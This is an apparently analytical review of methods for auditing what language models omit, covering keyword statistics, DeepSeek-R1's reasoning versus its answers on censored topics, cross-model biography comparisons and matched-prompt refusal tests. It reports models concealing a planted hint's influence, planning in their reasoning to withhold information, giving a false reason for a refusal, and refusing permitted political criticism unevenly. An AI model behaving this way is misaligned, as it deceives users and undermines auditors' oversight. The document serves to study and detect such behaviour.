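They then recruited 400 people, mostly from Africa, to choose between pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of these words they contained. After exclusions, 52.4% of the 4,039 choices favoured the version with more of the words. Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant. But their main test treats every choice as independent, even though each person made up to 20 choices and the study used only 30 pairs. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its significance test compares 52.4% with zero instead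 of 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which is weak evidence that raters prefer these words.

The comparison between the two versions of Llama is more convincing, and an auditor could also use it to find omissions. Relative frequencies add up to 100%, so if training makes some words more common, others must become rarer. Juzek and Ward concentrate on the words that became more common. The other end of the same list would show which words a model used before preference training but rarely used afterwards. Those would be much better candidates for learned avoidance than words that the base version also lacks, since the cause of those absences probably lies earlier, for example in the training texts.

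### Twenty occurrences in one abstract

In the first worked example, a word occurred 20 times in a million words of human text and never in a million words from the model. Suppose each corpus consists of 5,000 abstracts of 200 words, and an abstract containing the word is equally likely to be in either corpus. If the 20 occurrences are in 20 different abstracts, the chance that all 20 abstracts are in the human corpus is about one in a million. If they are all in a single abstract about an unusual enzyme, the chance that it is in the human corpus is one in two. *G*² is 27.7 in both cases because the formula uses only the totals. The same problem arises when many answers come from a single prompt.

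In an example from Sönning, two corpora each contain ten texts of 2,000 words, and a word occurs 130 times in one corpus and 22 times in the other. If the second corpus were a model's output, the word would be a strong negative keyword, with a *p*-value below 10^−16 on the log-likelihood test. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks the 20 texts by how often the word occurs in each, gives a *p*-value of 0.022. A test that counts only the texts containing the word, eight in one corpus and five in the other, gives 0.155.

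A word can appear in a keyword list because a few texts use it heavily. Wulff and Gries compared ten years of articles in the journal *Corpus Linguistics and Linguistic Theory* with articles in two rival journals. "Hebrew", "Danish" and "Nepali" were keywords of the first journal because a handful of its articles used them heavily. This could lead a reader to conclude that the rival journals neglect these languages.

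Juzek and Ward found a similar case. "Radar" was far more common in the output of the trained Llama than in that of the base version, because several of the PubMed abstracts were about radar and only the trained version stayed on the subject. A list of the base version's negative keywords would include "radar", although the two versions really differ in how well they keep to a topic.

Linguists have several measures of dispersion that can detect such words. The simplest, text dispersion, is the share of texts that contain the word. Wulff and Gries object that this ignores the length of the texts and how often the word occurs in each. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead. If *p* is a text's share of the word's occurrences and *q* is its share of the whole corpus, the divergence is the sum of *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*) over all texts. It is 0 if the word is spread perfectly evenly and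 grows as its occurrences bunch together. Wulff and Gries convert it to a scale from 0 (bunched) to 1 (even).

This measure is of little help with rare words in short texts. On the converted scale, a word that appears once in each of 20 abstracts, out of 5,000 of equal length, scores about 0.0003, and a word that appears in only one abstract scores even closer to 0. Both scores are practically 0, although the first word is good evidence of an omission and the second is not. Counting the abstracts that contain each word, 20 against 1, easily separates them.

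Sönning compared how well 32 keyness measures identify verbs typical of academic writing. He divided a large collection of academic texts and fiction into 100 smaller samples, ranked 700 verbs by each measure, and checked the rankings against an established list that included 223 of those verbs. A measure's coverage is the share of those 223 verbs that appear in its top 223.

| Measure | Coverage | Consistency between samples |
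|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon rank-sum test | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Difference in text dispersion | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Log-likelihood test | 0.48 | 0.81 |

A random ranking would score about 0.32, so the log-likelihood test did only moderately better than chance. It is also the most popular measure, used in about 80% of the 47 keyness studies that Sönning reviewed. A frequency measure based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence scored lowest, at 0.30, though Wulff and Gries combine their version with word frequency and dispersion instead of using it alone.

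The test somewhat favours measures of dispersion, because the established list relied partly on dispersion. The texts also averaged about 5,000 words, far longer than an abstract or a typical chatbot answer. Still, the result should carry over to omissions for any measure that treats the two corpora alike, because verbs that are typical of academic writing when compared with fiction are also negative keywords of fiction. A reasonable approach is to rank words with the Wilcoxon test or by the difference in text dispersion, and to use *G*² only as a rough filter.

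### Which human texts to compare with

The choice of reference corpus can change the list of underused words more than the choice of formula. If an auditor compared a model's abstracts with general English, *yesterday* and *said* would be among the strongest negative keywords, because abstracts rarely use those words whether a person or a model writes them.

Prentice, Knight and colleagues (2021), in *Problematising characteristicness*, compared four sets of 500 abstracts on genetics, immunology and psychiatry with each other rather than with a general corpus, because they expected that general English would make most of the specialist vocabulary look distinctive. Each word's keyness therefore depended on which other sets were in the comparison. "Human" was a keyword of immunology and underused in psychiatry, perhaps because immunologists can study both human and animal cells in the laboratory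 and have to say which. The psychiatry abstracts do use the word less often, but they aren't omitting anything.

Fifteen experts, five per field, then rated 198 of the key items. They agreed that 56 of them, or 28%, were highly characteristic of their field. The share was 46% in genetics, 31% in immunology and 20% in psychiatry. They agreed that another 41 items were not characteristic, and they reached no clear agreement on 88.

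Part of the trouble was that the experts had different ideas of what "characteristic" means. When Prentice and colleagues asked them to name typical terms before seeing the list, the experts mostly named different ones. They rated only overused items, and underused ones would probably be harder to judge because a reader has to imagine what else the text could have included. An auditor should expect many statistically sound negative keywords to mean little to a specialist.

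The words that models overuse also vary by genre. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) took 27 words that earlier work had found models overusing in scientific English and found that models also overused 22 of them in English news, but not "realm", "surpass" or three others. A reference corpus from a different genre than the model's text would mix differences between genres with differences between model and human writing. For example, full papers contain "section" and "figure" far more often than abstracts do, so comparing a model's abstracts with complete human papers would show a large but meaningless shortage of both words.

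The date of the reference corpus is harder to choose, because recent human texts share the model's topics but models helped to write many of them. If a model wrote 30% of the reference corpus, the word from the earlier example, which the model uses half as often as people do, would appear there at 85% of the human rate. The model's shortfall would then appear to be 41% instead of 50%, and it would fall to zero if the model had written the whole corpus.

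Models have also changed the writing of some groups of authors more than others. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) found large changes in the English of Chinese, Japanese and Korean authors and minimal or inconsistent changes among German and French authors. A recent corpus of English papers by German and French authors might therefore be closer to unassisted writing, but it would also differ from other papers in ways unrelated to models.

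Texts from before ChatGPT avoid this problem, but they cover older topics, so words such as *embedding* can seem underused in a newer model's output just because researchers now study other topics. Matched pairs, in which the model rewrites or continues an older human text, are the best available compromise, and most of the studies here use some version of them.

Comparing a human text with a model's rewrite of it may hide omissions that would appear if the model wrote from scratch, because the rewrite borrows much of the original's vocabulary. Comparing a human text with a model's continuation can instead exaggerate omissions. In Juzek and Ward's 2025 design, the real second half of an abstract often reports results that the model had no way of knowing, so the model's version will lack the words for those results.

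### Length and synonyms

Differences in length can create false omissions even between matched texts. In Huang and colleagues' collection of academic papers, the human texts averaged 170 words and Llama's rewrites 145. If a word occurs at random at a rate of once per 1,000 words in both, it will appear in about 16% of the human texts and 13% of the rewrites. Comparing text dispersion will then make Llama appear to underuse the word, even though the rates are the same.

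Counting per million words avoids that error but can introduce another. Some words, such as "conclusion", tend to occur once per abstract, whatever its length. If people and the model both use the word exactly once per abstract, the shorter rewrites will seem to overuse it by 17%. A model that writes longer abstracts than people do will seem to underuse it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that human abstracts also vary more in length, so matching the average length is not enough. Comparing texts of similar length, or cutting the longer text in each pair to the length of the shorter, reduces the problem, though cutting can remove words that usually come at the end.

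Synonyms are a more common cause of false omissions. Huang and colleagues found that models use a wider range of synonyms. Suppose people express an idea with one word, 100 times per million words, and a model expresses it just as often but alternates equally between that word and three synonyms. In corpora of a million words each, the word has a log ratio of −2 and a *G*² of 48, so it looks like a strong negative keyword even though the model hasn't left out the idea. Something similar happens when a model writes *utilize* for *use*.

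An auditor who compares two models can make the reverse error. Rayson and Potts cite the linguist Paul Baker's warning that if *large* is a keyword of one corpus, a reader may conclude that size matters more there, even though *huge* may be equally common in both. Baker recommends adding a third corpus. An auditor could compare each model with human texts as well as with the other model, which would also reveal words that both models underuse.

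Grouping related words deals with some of these problems. Prentice and colleagues combined "antigen", "antigens", "antigenic" and "antigenicity" into one word family. Other researchers use software that sorts words by meaning. Rayson and Potts describe Jonathan Culpeper's study of *Romeo and Juliet*, in which only five of the 77 words listed under Romeo's key categories were keywords individually. The others were too rare to stand out.

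Grouping related words also makes omissions easier to detect. If people use ten related words twice each in a million words and a model uses none of them in a sample of the same size, *G*² is only 2.8 for each word but 27.7 for the ten together, the same as for one word with 20 occurrences. As with single terms, the auditor has to choose the groups before looking at the counts. The software that assigns words to categories in Culpeper's study is about 91% accurate on modern general English, and a 9% error rate could hide a small omission or create a false one.

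## What DeepSeek-R1 reasons about but leaves out of its answers

Human texts are an awkward standard for a model's output because they often differ from it in genre, date and length. A reasoning model's answer can also be compared with the reasoning that the same model wrote on the same subject just before answering. If the reasoning discusses a protest that the answer never mentions, the omission is probably not due to ignorance.

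DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, shows its reasoning in full. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) uses this reasoning to look for political omissions in the model's answers.

### 646 topics from a censorship archive

Qiu and colleagues took 646 topics from China Digital Times, a news organisation that archives articles censored in China. Each topic had at least one suppressed article. They classed 286 as episodic, meaning tied to particular events, and 360 as thematic. They also picked 20 baseline topics unrelated to China, including the 2023 Maui wildfires, global warming and "Florida Man".

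In February and March 2025, the researchers sent the topics to R1 in Chinese through DeepSeek's API. The prompt for sensitive topics asked R1 to comment on "this social issue in China", while the baseline prompt left out "in China". A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the sensitivity of the topics or from how R1 writes about China in general. Including harmless Chinese topics, such as pandas or high-speed trains, would have separated these two explanations.

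Twelve sensitive topics got no reply. Four produced the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight produced a blank. A filter outside the model may be responsible. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a filter on the company's official service that checks each question against a list of keywords. It sends any matches to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which can have the exchange retracted. One of V3's instructions is to check that replies comply with local policies and laws. As described, this filter removes whole exchanges rather than editing them, so it would not explain an answer that leaves out only part of a subject.

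### Answers with none of the topic's words

For the other 634 topics, Qiu and colleagues split each topic's name into words and counted how many appeared in the reasoning and how many in the answer. The relevance score is the answer count divided by the reasoning count, times 100. If four of a topic's words appear in the reasoning and one in the answer, the score is 25.

Seventy-two topics scored zero, meaning the answer contained none of the topic's words although the reasoning contained at least one. (Qiu and colleagues call this 11.1% of non-empty replies, but 72 is 11.1% of all 646 topics and 11.4% of those with a reply.) None of the baseline topics scored zero, which isn't surprising because there were only 20. If the 72 zeros had fallen at random among all 654 topics with a reply, including the baseline, there would be about a 9% chance that no baseline topic scored zero.

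The full range of scores is better evidence. Qiu and colleagues compared baseline and sensitive topics with the Mann-Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. Baseline topics scored higher, with a *p*-value of 0.001 for episodic topics and 0.029 for thematic ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, at least for the episodic topics.

It's less clear that a low score means R1 withheld something it knew. Models often begin their reasoning by restating the question, so a topic's name can appear there even if the model knows nothing about it. The score also depends on how many words the name has. The sensitive topic "VPN" scores zero if the answer uses a different term instead, while the baseline topic "2022 Nord Stream Gas Pipeline Leak" scores zero only if all its words are missing.

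Most of the 72 answers were on subjects involving criticism of the Chinese government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Zeros were most common for topics about legal institutions, politics and history, and there were none for technology or the environment. Differences in the length of topic names would not obviously produce this pattern.

### An expected answer from another model

To identify what R1's answers omitted, Qiu and colleagues compared them with the output DeepSeek-V3 gave when prompted with R1's reasoning, word for word. They treated this as the "expected response".

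They did this because they understood R1 to work in two stages, with a base model writing the answer from the finished reasoning. But DeepSeek's API guide describes a single model that generates the reasoning and then the answer. V3's text is therefore what a different model wrote when given R1's reasoning, rather than what R1 would have written without interference.

V3 also leaves things out. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and found that V3 censored 13.4% of them. If V3 leaves a subject out of the expected response and R1 leaves it out of the answer, the comparison doesn't detect the omission.

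Qiu and colleagues measured how similar R1's reasoning was to its answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the baseline, technology and history groups had no score below 0.40. They read this as a sign that R1's answers follow its reasoning more closely on those subjects. But these are three of the four smallest groups, with about 20 topics each, and a small group is less likely to contain a very low score. The largest group, on COVID-19 and public health, has 103 topics.

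The similarity formula, as printed, also ignores the words that are missing from the answer. It weights each word by log(2/(1 + *d*)), where *d* is how many of the two texts contain the word, so a word in only one text gets a weight of log(1), or zero. Words in both texts get a negative weight, although Qiu and colleagues say that all the values are non-negative. Their software probably used a different version of the formula.

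The history topics show how the method can fail even with a correct formula. About a quarter of them triggered some form of censorship, yet the answers and expected responses were very similar. Qiu and colleagues suggest that R1 may have drifted away from the prompt in both its reasoning and its answer.

### "Review", "objective" and "suggestion"

Qiu and colleagues then listed the words that most often appeared in the expected response but not in the answer.

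| Word | Thematic topics (of 360) | Episodic topics (of 286) |
|---|---|---|
| review / comment | 114 | 103 |
| dimension | 91 | 87 |
| objective | 87 | 82 |
| core | 68 | 69 |
| suggestion | not in top ten | 83 |
| government | 66 | not in top list |
| transparency | not in top ten | 52 |

The paper concludes that R1 tends to avoid evaluation and analytical depth on sensitive topics. A more mundane explanation is that V3 was assessing the text it received. That text was a page of someone else's notes, apparently without the question that prompted them, and a natural response to such a page is to assess it. An assessment that calls the notes objective, praises them for covering several dimensions and suggests improvements would contain most of the words at the top of the list. R1's answer would lack those words because R1 was writing about the topic, not the notes.

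Some of these words could also have come directly from the reasoning. A model's plan for an answer may include notes to be "objective" and to cover several "dimensions", and the answer may then use neither word because finished text ordinarily leaves out the plan.

The counts fit these explanations fairly well. "Review" was missing from the answers for 32% of thematic topics and 36% of episodic ones, and "objective" for 24% and 29%. These rates are similar even though the subjects are very different, which suggests that the words come from the task. The omission of "government" and "transparency" fits political avoidance better.

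Several tests could distinguish the explanations. The simplest is to read a sample of V3's texts and count how many assess the notes instead of discussing the topic. An auditor could also list the missing words for the baseline topics, for which Qiu and colleagues also generated expected responses. If "objective" and "suggestion" are missing just as often from answers about wildfires and the Nobel Prize, their absence has nothing to do with Chinese politics. A third test is to give V3 the original question and the reasoning, and ask it to write the answer.

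The best test would use only R1, without V3. Because R1's weights are public, an auditor can run the model, stop it at the end of its reasoning and have it generate twenty answers from that same reasoning. A word that appears throughout the reasoning but in none of the twenty answers is a much better candidate for a systematic omission than a word missing from a single answer. Even a word that appears in half of the answers has a 50% chance of being missing from any one of them.

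### Which words survive a stricter test

A list of words missing from the answers shows only part of the difference between the answers and the expected responses. Two texts on the same subject always differ, so the expected responses must also lack some of the answers' words. Qiu and colleagues therefore counted, for each word, the topics where it was rarer in the answer and the topics where it was rarer in the expected response. They reported words for which one count was at least twice the other, but did not test whether the difference was significant.

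A sign test can check whether one text avoids a word. If neither does, each text should use the word less often than the other in about half of the topics where their counts differ. "Official" was rarer in the answer for 18 thematic topics and rarer in the expected response for 3. The probability of a split at least this uneven in 21 fair coin tosses is about 0.0015.

That would be convincing if "official" were the only word tested. If the comparison covered 1,000 words, a Bonferroni correction would require a *p*-value below 0.00005. The table shows the test results for some of the published counts.

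| Word | Topics | Rarer in R1's answer | Rarer in expected response | Sign test *p*-value | Passes for 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | thematic | 220 | 84 | below 10^−14 | yes |
| analysis | thematic | 65 | 13 | 0.000000002 | yes |
| government | thematic | 77 | 29 | 0.000003 | yes |
| official | thematic | 18 | 3 | 0.0015 | no |
| media | episodic | 25 | 6 | 0.0009 | no |
| oversight | episodic | 18 | 5 | 0.011 | no |
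| innovation | thematic | 17 | 49 | 0.0001 | no |

Of the 20 results that Qiu and colleagues list, five pass: "China" and "analysis" in both groups of topics, and "government" in the thematic group. "Analysis" is another word that V3 might use to describe a page of notes. "China" was in every sensitive prompt, so R1 could answer without repeating it, while V3 might need to name the country the notes were about. "Government" is therefore the best evidence of a political omission, unless R1 used a synonym such as "the authorities". All of these results also depend on the two texts being about the same length.

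None of the words that were more common in R1's answers passes. Qiu and colleagues suggest that four of them, including "innovation" and "enhance", may be traces of propaganda, because they are among the 500 most frequent words in the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. But the most frequent words in any newspaper include many ordinary ones. A keyness test against other Chinese newspapers would show whether the *People's Daily* uses these words unusually often. One of the four, "influence", was more common in R1's answers on thematic topics but rarer in those on episodic topics.

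### Replies with no reasoning at all

Naseh and colleagues, by contrast, report that R1 typically skipped the reasoning when it censored a reply. Of the 10,030 censored replies, 97.3% were stock statements favourable to China and the rest were refusals. The results were almost the same when they translated the prompts into Chinese.

If the chain of thought is empty, the auditor has nothing to compare the answer with. The auditor also can't calculate the relevance score, because that would require dividing by zero.

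The two studies' results are hard to reconcile, even though both drew their topics from China Digital Times. Qiu and colleagues found reasoning about every topic that got a reply, and classed only 13% of topics as censored. Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive categories, and R1 censored all 30 in 66 of the categories. Qiu and colleagues are wrong to attribute the higher rate to distilled models (smaller models trained on R1's outputs), because Naseh and colleagues obtained it from R1 itself, and the distilled models censored at most 0.3% of the prompts.

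Part of the difference probably comes from what each study counts. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. Naseh and colleagues count this as censorship. The reply would pass the keyword standard because it mentions Taiwan and independence, although it leaves out the requested history.

Missing reasoning might itself be a warning sign. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 300 responses from DeepSeek-R1-70B, one of the distilled models. Half of the responses were refusals. The reasoning stopped as soon as it began in 96% of the refusals. But only 60% of the responses where this happened were refusals, which implies that it also happened in about 64% of the non-refusals. Some of these non-refusals were short, harmless answers,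 and others were longer statements of official Chinese positions. When the model was forced to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three, so skipping the reasoning does little to cause refusals.

Even when R1 does reason, its reasoning can be censored too. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* report, the training reward for helpfulness was based only on the final answer, but the reward for harmlessness also covered the reasoning. If DeepSeek's safety guidelines treated a political subject as harmful, training would have discouraged R1 from mentioning it in either its reasoning or its answer.

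A list of facts avoids this problem. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) pairs 90 questions on topics censored in China with facts taken from an uncensored model. The censored models sometimes answered correctly, so they had at least some of the knowledge they usually withheld.

### Influences that answers don't mention

Reasoning and answers also diverge on non-political questions. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with a misleading hint. One hint claimed that unauthorised access to the answer key had revealed the correct option. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and answer for words associated with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

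| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

This design has an advantage over the DeepSeek audit because the researcher planted the influence and knows what a candid answer would mention. However, some of the models may have picked the wrong option without being influenced by the hint.

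Answer-only cases are rare mostly because the hint keywords appear much less often in the answers than in the reasoning, though Young treats their rarity as confirmation that the divergence is systematic. The keywords appear in 87.8% of the reasoning texts and 32.8% of the answers, so reasoning-only cases must outnumber answer-only cases by 55 percentage points, whatever the cause. The reasoning typically ran to thousands of tokens (words or word fragments), so it had far more room for keywords, and some of them, such as "pattern" and "source", are common words.

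Many answers from the models that diverged most were a single letter. An answer of "C" cannot include the word "professor", so it is no better evidence of avoidance than a refusal. Counting only answers that give an explanation would be fairer.

Some longer answers are much harder to excuse. On a medical question, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included evidence for option B, but its answer supported option D, which the hint suggested, with a detailed biological argument that appeared nowhere in the reasoning. The reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B even included a plan not to state that an option was false. One example like this is better evidence of concealment than many missing keywords, because the decision to withhold information is visible in the reasoning.

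In 23.7% of its cases, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned something in its reasoning but not in its answer, which made it one of the more open models in the study. This shows that R1 often leaves things out of its answers even on subjects in which the Chinese government has no interest, though the figure isn't directly comparable with results on the 72 political topics. An audit of political omissions therefore needs a baseline for how often a model's reasoning and answers ordinarily differ, measured on more than 20 topics.

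Divergence can also be a plain error. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases where a model reasons to the correct answer but then gives a wrong one under pressure from the user. In 84% of such cases with Qwen3-32B, the correct letter was still the most probable one immediately after the reasoning ended, so the error arose while the model was writing its reply.

### Hidden and summarised reasoning

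An auditor can compare reasoning with answers only if the developer releases the reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (March 2026) listed DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as providing raw reasoning, and OpenAI and Google as providing only summaries. It also listed Anthropic's API as providing raw reasoning, but that is out of date. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summaries, and the newest models omit them unless the user asks for them.

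*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that a summary of a model's reasoning may drop hesitations and self-corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A summary can also distort a count of omissions. Suppose a term appears in 40% of a model's reasoning texts and 10% of its answers. If the summariser keeps the term half the time, the auditor finds it in 20% of the summaries, and the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 10. If the summariser always omits the term, it will seem more common in the answers than in the reasoning.

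OpenAI does not show reasoning tokens through its API, but it reports how many the model used, so an auditor could check whether that number drops sharply for sensitive questions compared with harmless ones of similar difficulty. For a model that behaved like R1 in the study by Naseh and colleagues, the number would fall to almost zero. Models also reason less about easy questions, so the auditor could use a low count only to decide which answers to read first.

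## Political biographies written by 14 models

When a developer hides a model's reasoning, an auditor can still compare the model's answers with those of other models. If nearly every model mentions that a general committed war crimes and one model doesn't, the omission needs an explanation. Noels and colleagues made this comparison using short biographies of 2,371 political figures.

The biographies came from a dataset that Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues built for *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), which compared the political leanings of models. They started from a database of 88,937 well-known people and kept the more prominent ones who were born after 1850 and had Wikipedia summaries in all six official languages of the United Nations. They then sent each model the words "Tell me about" and a name, without mentioning that politics was the subject. Noels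 and colleagues kept only the politicians, soldiers, activists, diplomats and political scientists, and dropped the smallest models, which often fail to recognise people.

That left 14 models and 156,486 answers. The total is exactly 66 answers per person, which suggests one answer from each combination of model and language. A judging model compared every answer with the person's Wikipedia summary and classified 8.8% as not matching the person and 3.3%, about 5,200, as refusals. Most of the answers date from late 2024, so they come from models that newer ones have since replaced.

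### Who refuses to discuss whom

Only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned error messages. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, gave canned replies, as Baidu's Wenxiaoyan occasionally did. Noels and colleagues interpret both kinds of response as signs of a filter outside the model. Every model also generated some refusals itself, and YandexGPT, Qwen and the French model Mistral did so most often.

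GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about people born in China than about others. Gemini with its default safety filters refused often overall, and most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Noels and colleagues conclude that models mostly censor for a domestic audience. The birthplace results support this better than the language results, because DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, not Chinese.

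Not all of these refusals show avoidance. DeepSeek's reply that it could not answer a question about the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo probably does. But the judging model also counted as a refusal Gemini's reply that two famous people are called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut.

Refusals also affect the omission rates, which cover only the figures a model discussed. If DeepSeek refuses to discuss the most sensitive Chinese figures, its omission rate for China depends on the less sensitive ones. This may partly explain why models in the study tended to have a high refusal rate or a high omission rate, but rarely both. Wenxiaoyan, for example, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a lot about them.

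### Twelve models out of 14

To find omissions, Noels and colleagues had another model check each biography against 59 norms: 17 UN development goals, 28 human rights and 14 international crimes, such as genocide and corruption. The model recorded whether the biography credited the person with advancing each norm, accused the person of violating it, or did both or neither. The researchers counted praise or an accusation as agreed if at least 80% of the models with a valid answer included it.

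A heatmap shows, for each model and region of birth, the share of figures for whom the model left out at least one item that the panel agreed on. In English, the only language that all 14 models support, the panel agreed on at least one crime for 310 figures from the group "other developed countries". GPT-4o left out such a crime for 9% of them. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT tended to have the highest omission rates. The models differed considerably in how much they omitted about figures from some regions, particularly China, but Noels and colleagues describe the results as "not clear cut".

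One reason is that the models reached a consensus on a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China (16%), compared with 102 of 408 from other Asian countries (25%). This difference could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.13). With nine figures, a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points.

The 80% rule also misses omissions shared by all three Chinese models on the panel (DeepSeek, Qwen and Wenxiaoyan), though it can catch one that avoids a subject alone. An item counts as consensus only if at least 12 of the 14 models mention it. If all three Chinese models leave out the same accusation against a Chinese leader, at most 11 models (79%) mention it, so the rule doesn't count its absence as an omission.

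### How many omissions to expect by chance

Suppose that no model avoids anything and that each one has a 10% chance of omitting any given fact. The rule only considers facts that at most two models omit, which lowers the expected omission rate to 7.4%. But the heatmap counts a figure if the model left out *any* agreed item, so the expected rate for a figure with two agreed crimes is about 14%. GPT-4o's 9% is therefore no evidence of avoidance.

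The table gives the same calculation for other mention rates, assuming 14 valid and independent answers.

| Mention rate of every model | Chance that a fact reaches consensus | Share of consensus facts each model omits |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 84% | 7.4% |
| 80% | 45% | 10.4% |
| 70% | 16% | 11.9% |

As the mention rate falls from 95% to 70%, consensus becomes six times rarer, but the omission rate stays below 12%. It can't exceed 14.3%, because the consensus rule allows at most two of the 14 models to leave something out. A low average omission rate is therefore partly a product of the rule and doesn't show that models are thorough.

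A single model that avoids a subject would still stand out. If 13 models mention facts 90% of the time and one mentions them 30% of the time, that model will omit about 63% of the facts that reach consensus. One answer per figure is enough to detect this over 310 figures, but not over nine. A model with the chance rate of 7.4% has a 14% probability of omitting something for at least two of the nine figures, which the heatmap would show as 22% or more. About two of the 14 models would reach that level by chance.

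Repeated samples would settle most of these cases. If an auditor asks for ten new biographies of the same person, a model that mentions a fact 90% of the time has a 1.3% chance of leaving it out of four or more. A model that mentions it 30% of the time has a 99% chance. The auditor needs to retest only the figures for whom the rule found an omission. For GPT-4o and the 310 figures, that is about 28 people and 280 new answers, with less than one false alarm expected. The original answers should not count towards the ten, because the auditor chose these people based on omissions in those answers. Varying the wording of the request would also be better than sending it ten times unchanged.

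### Short answers and a mostly Western panel

A retest would show that a model reliably leaves something out, but not why. The three models with the highest omission rates also wrote the shortest biographies. Claude's averaged 1,011 tokens, Wenxiaoyan's 1,052 and YandexGPT's 1,155. GPT-4o's were the next shortest, at 1,687, and DeepSeek's were the longest, at 2,884.

Length alone could explain a large difference in omission rates. If a fact is equally likely to come up at any point in a biography, and biographies of 2,400 tokens omit it 10% of the time, then biographies of 1,050 tokens will omit it 37% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because writers put the most important facts first. Even so, the ranking of the models may depend more on how briefly they write than on what they avoid.

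An auditor could control for length by asking every model for 300 words. With the existing data, comparing each model with itself would be fairer, for example by subtracting Claude's omission rate for other figures from its rate for Chinese ones. Brevity affects both rates, so the subtraction would cancel most of its effect unless the model writes less about some people than others. There is no general sign that models write less about controversial figures, since every model's answers about figures with an agreed accusation were slightly longer than its average.

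The make-up of the panel is harder to correct for. Seven of the 14 models are American, including two versions of Gemini and two of Meta's Llama, whose outputs are unlikely to be fully independent. Only nine of the models are neither Chinese nor Russian, so if all 14 give valid answers, a consensus under the 80% rule needs at least three of the five Chinese and Russian models. This limits the risk of overstating other models' omissions because the panel is mostly Western.

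However, the rule does not address the opposite bias. If the biographies from the five Chinese and Russian models all include an accusation that an American general committed a war crime, and those from the other nine do not mention it, there is no consensus and therefore no omission under the rule. And if the biographies from all 14 models leave out the same fact, comparing them cannot reveal the omission.

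A standard that doesn't depend on the panel of models has to come from an outside source. Noels and colleagues already had a Wikipedia summary of every figure, but used it only to check that each answer was about the right person. Running the same 59 checks on the summaries would provide such a standard, though an imperfect one, since Wikipedia has gaps of its own and models that learned from it may share them.

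Grouping people by birthplace causes another problem, because the figures born in China include both leaders and opponents of the government. A model could leave out accusations against the leaders and praise for the opponents, and averaging over both groups would hide this. In this dataset, Buyl and colleagues found that the people whom American models rated much more favourably in English than Chinese models did in Chinese were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists.

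### Changing only the name

Politicians lead different lives, so a difference between two biographies may be justified. Protest flyers are easier to compare, because a model that will write a flyer against one government could write one against any other. Auditors make these comparisons with matched prompts, which keep the wording fixed and change only the person or government. The model's answers about one leader then serve as the reference for its answers about another.

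*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a study of this kind by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026, the Board tested ten models from six companies, including Meta, with seven prompts about authorities in ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board named four targets for each place, such as a leader, an office or the government as a whole, and sent each prompt five times per target. It switched off the hosting services' content filters and received 13,524 of a possible 14,000 responses.

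Two prompts asked for criticism, one for a protest flyer and one for a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. Three other prompts asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and the models refused 41% of those for both groups. They refused nearly all requests for material about violence, whatever the place. The difference between the groups is therefore specific to requests for criticism.

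It also varies widely between models.

| Model | Refused criticism, permissive places | Refused criticism, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refused about as often as several other models in the restrictive column, but it refused at a similar rate for the permissive places too. An auditor who looked only at the restrictive places might have concluded that it was protecting repressive governments.

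The five repetitions allow individual comparisons, which the single answers in the biography study did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers criticising King Charles III and none of the five criticising King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand. If it treated the two kings alike, the probability of such a complete split would be about 0.8%. Comparisons can also show that a model's explanation for refusing is false. The same model declined to write a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, saying its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers against President Trump.

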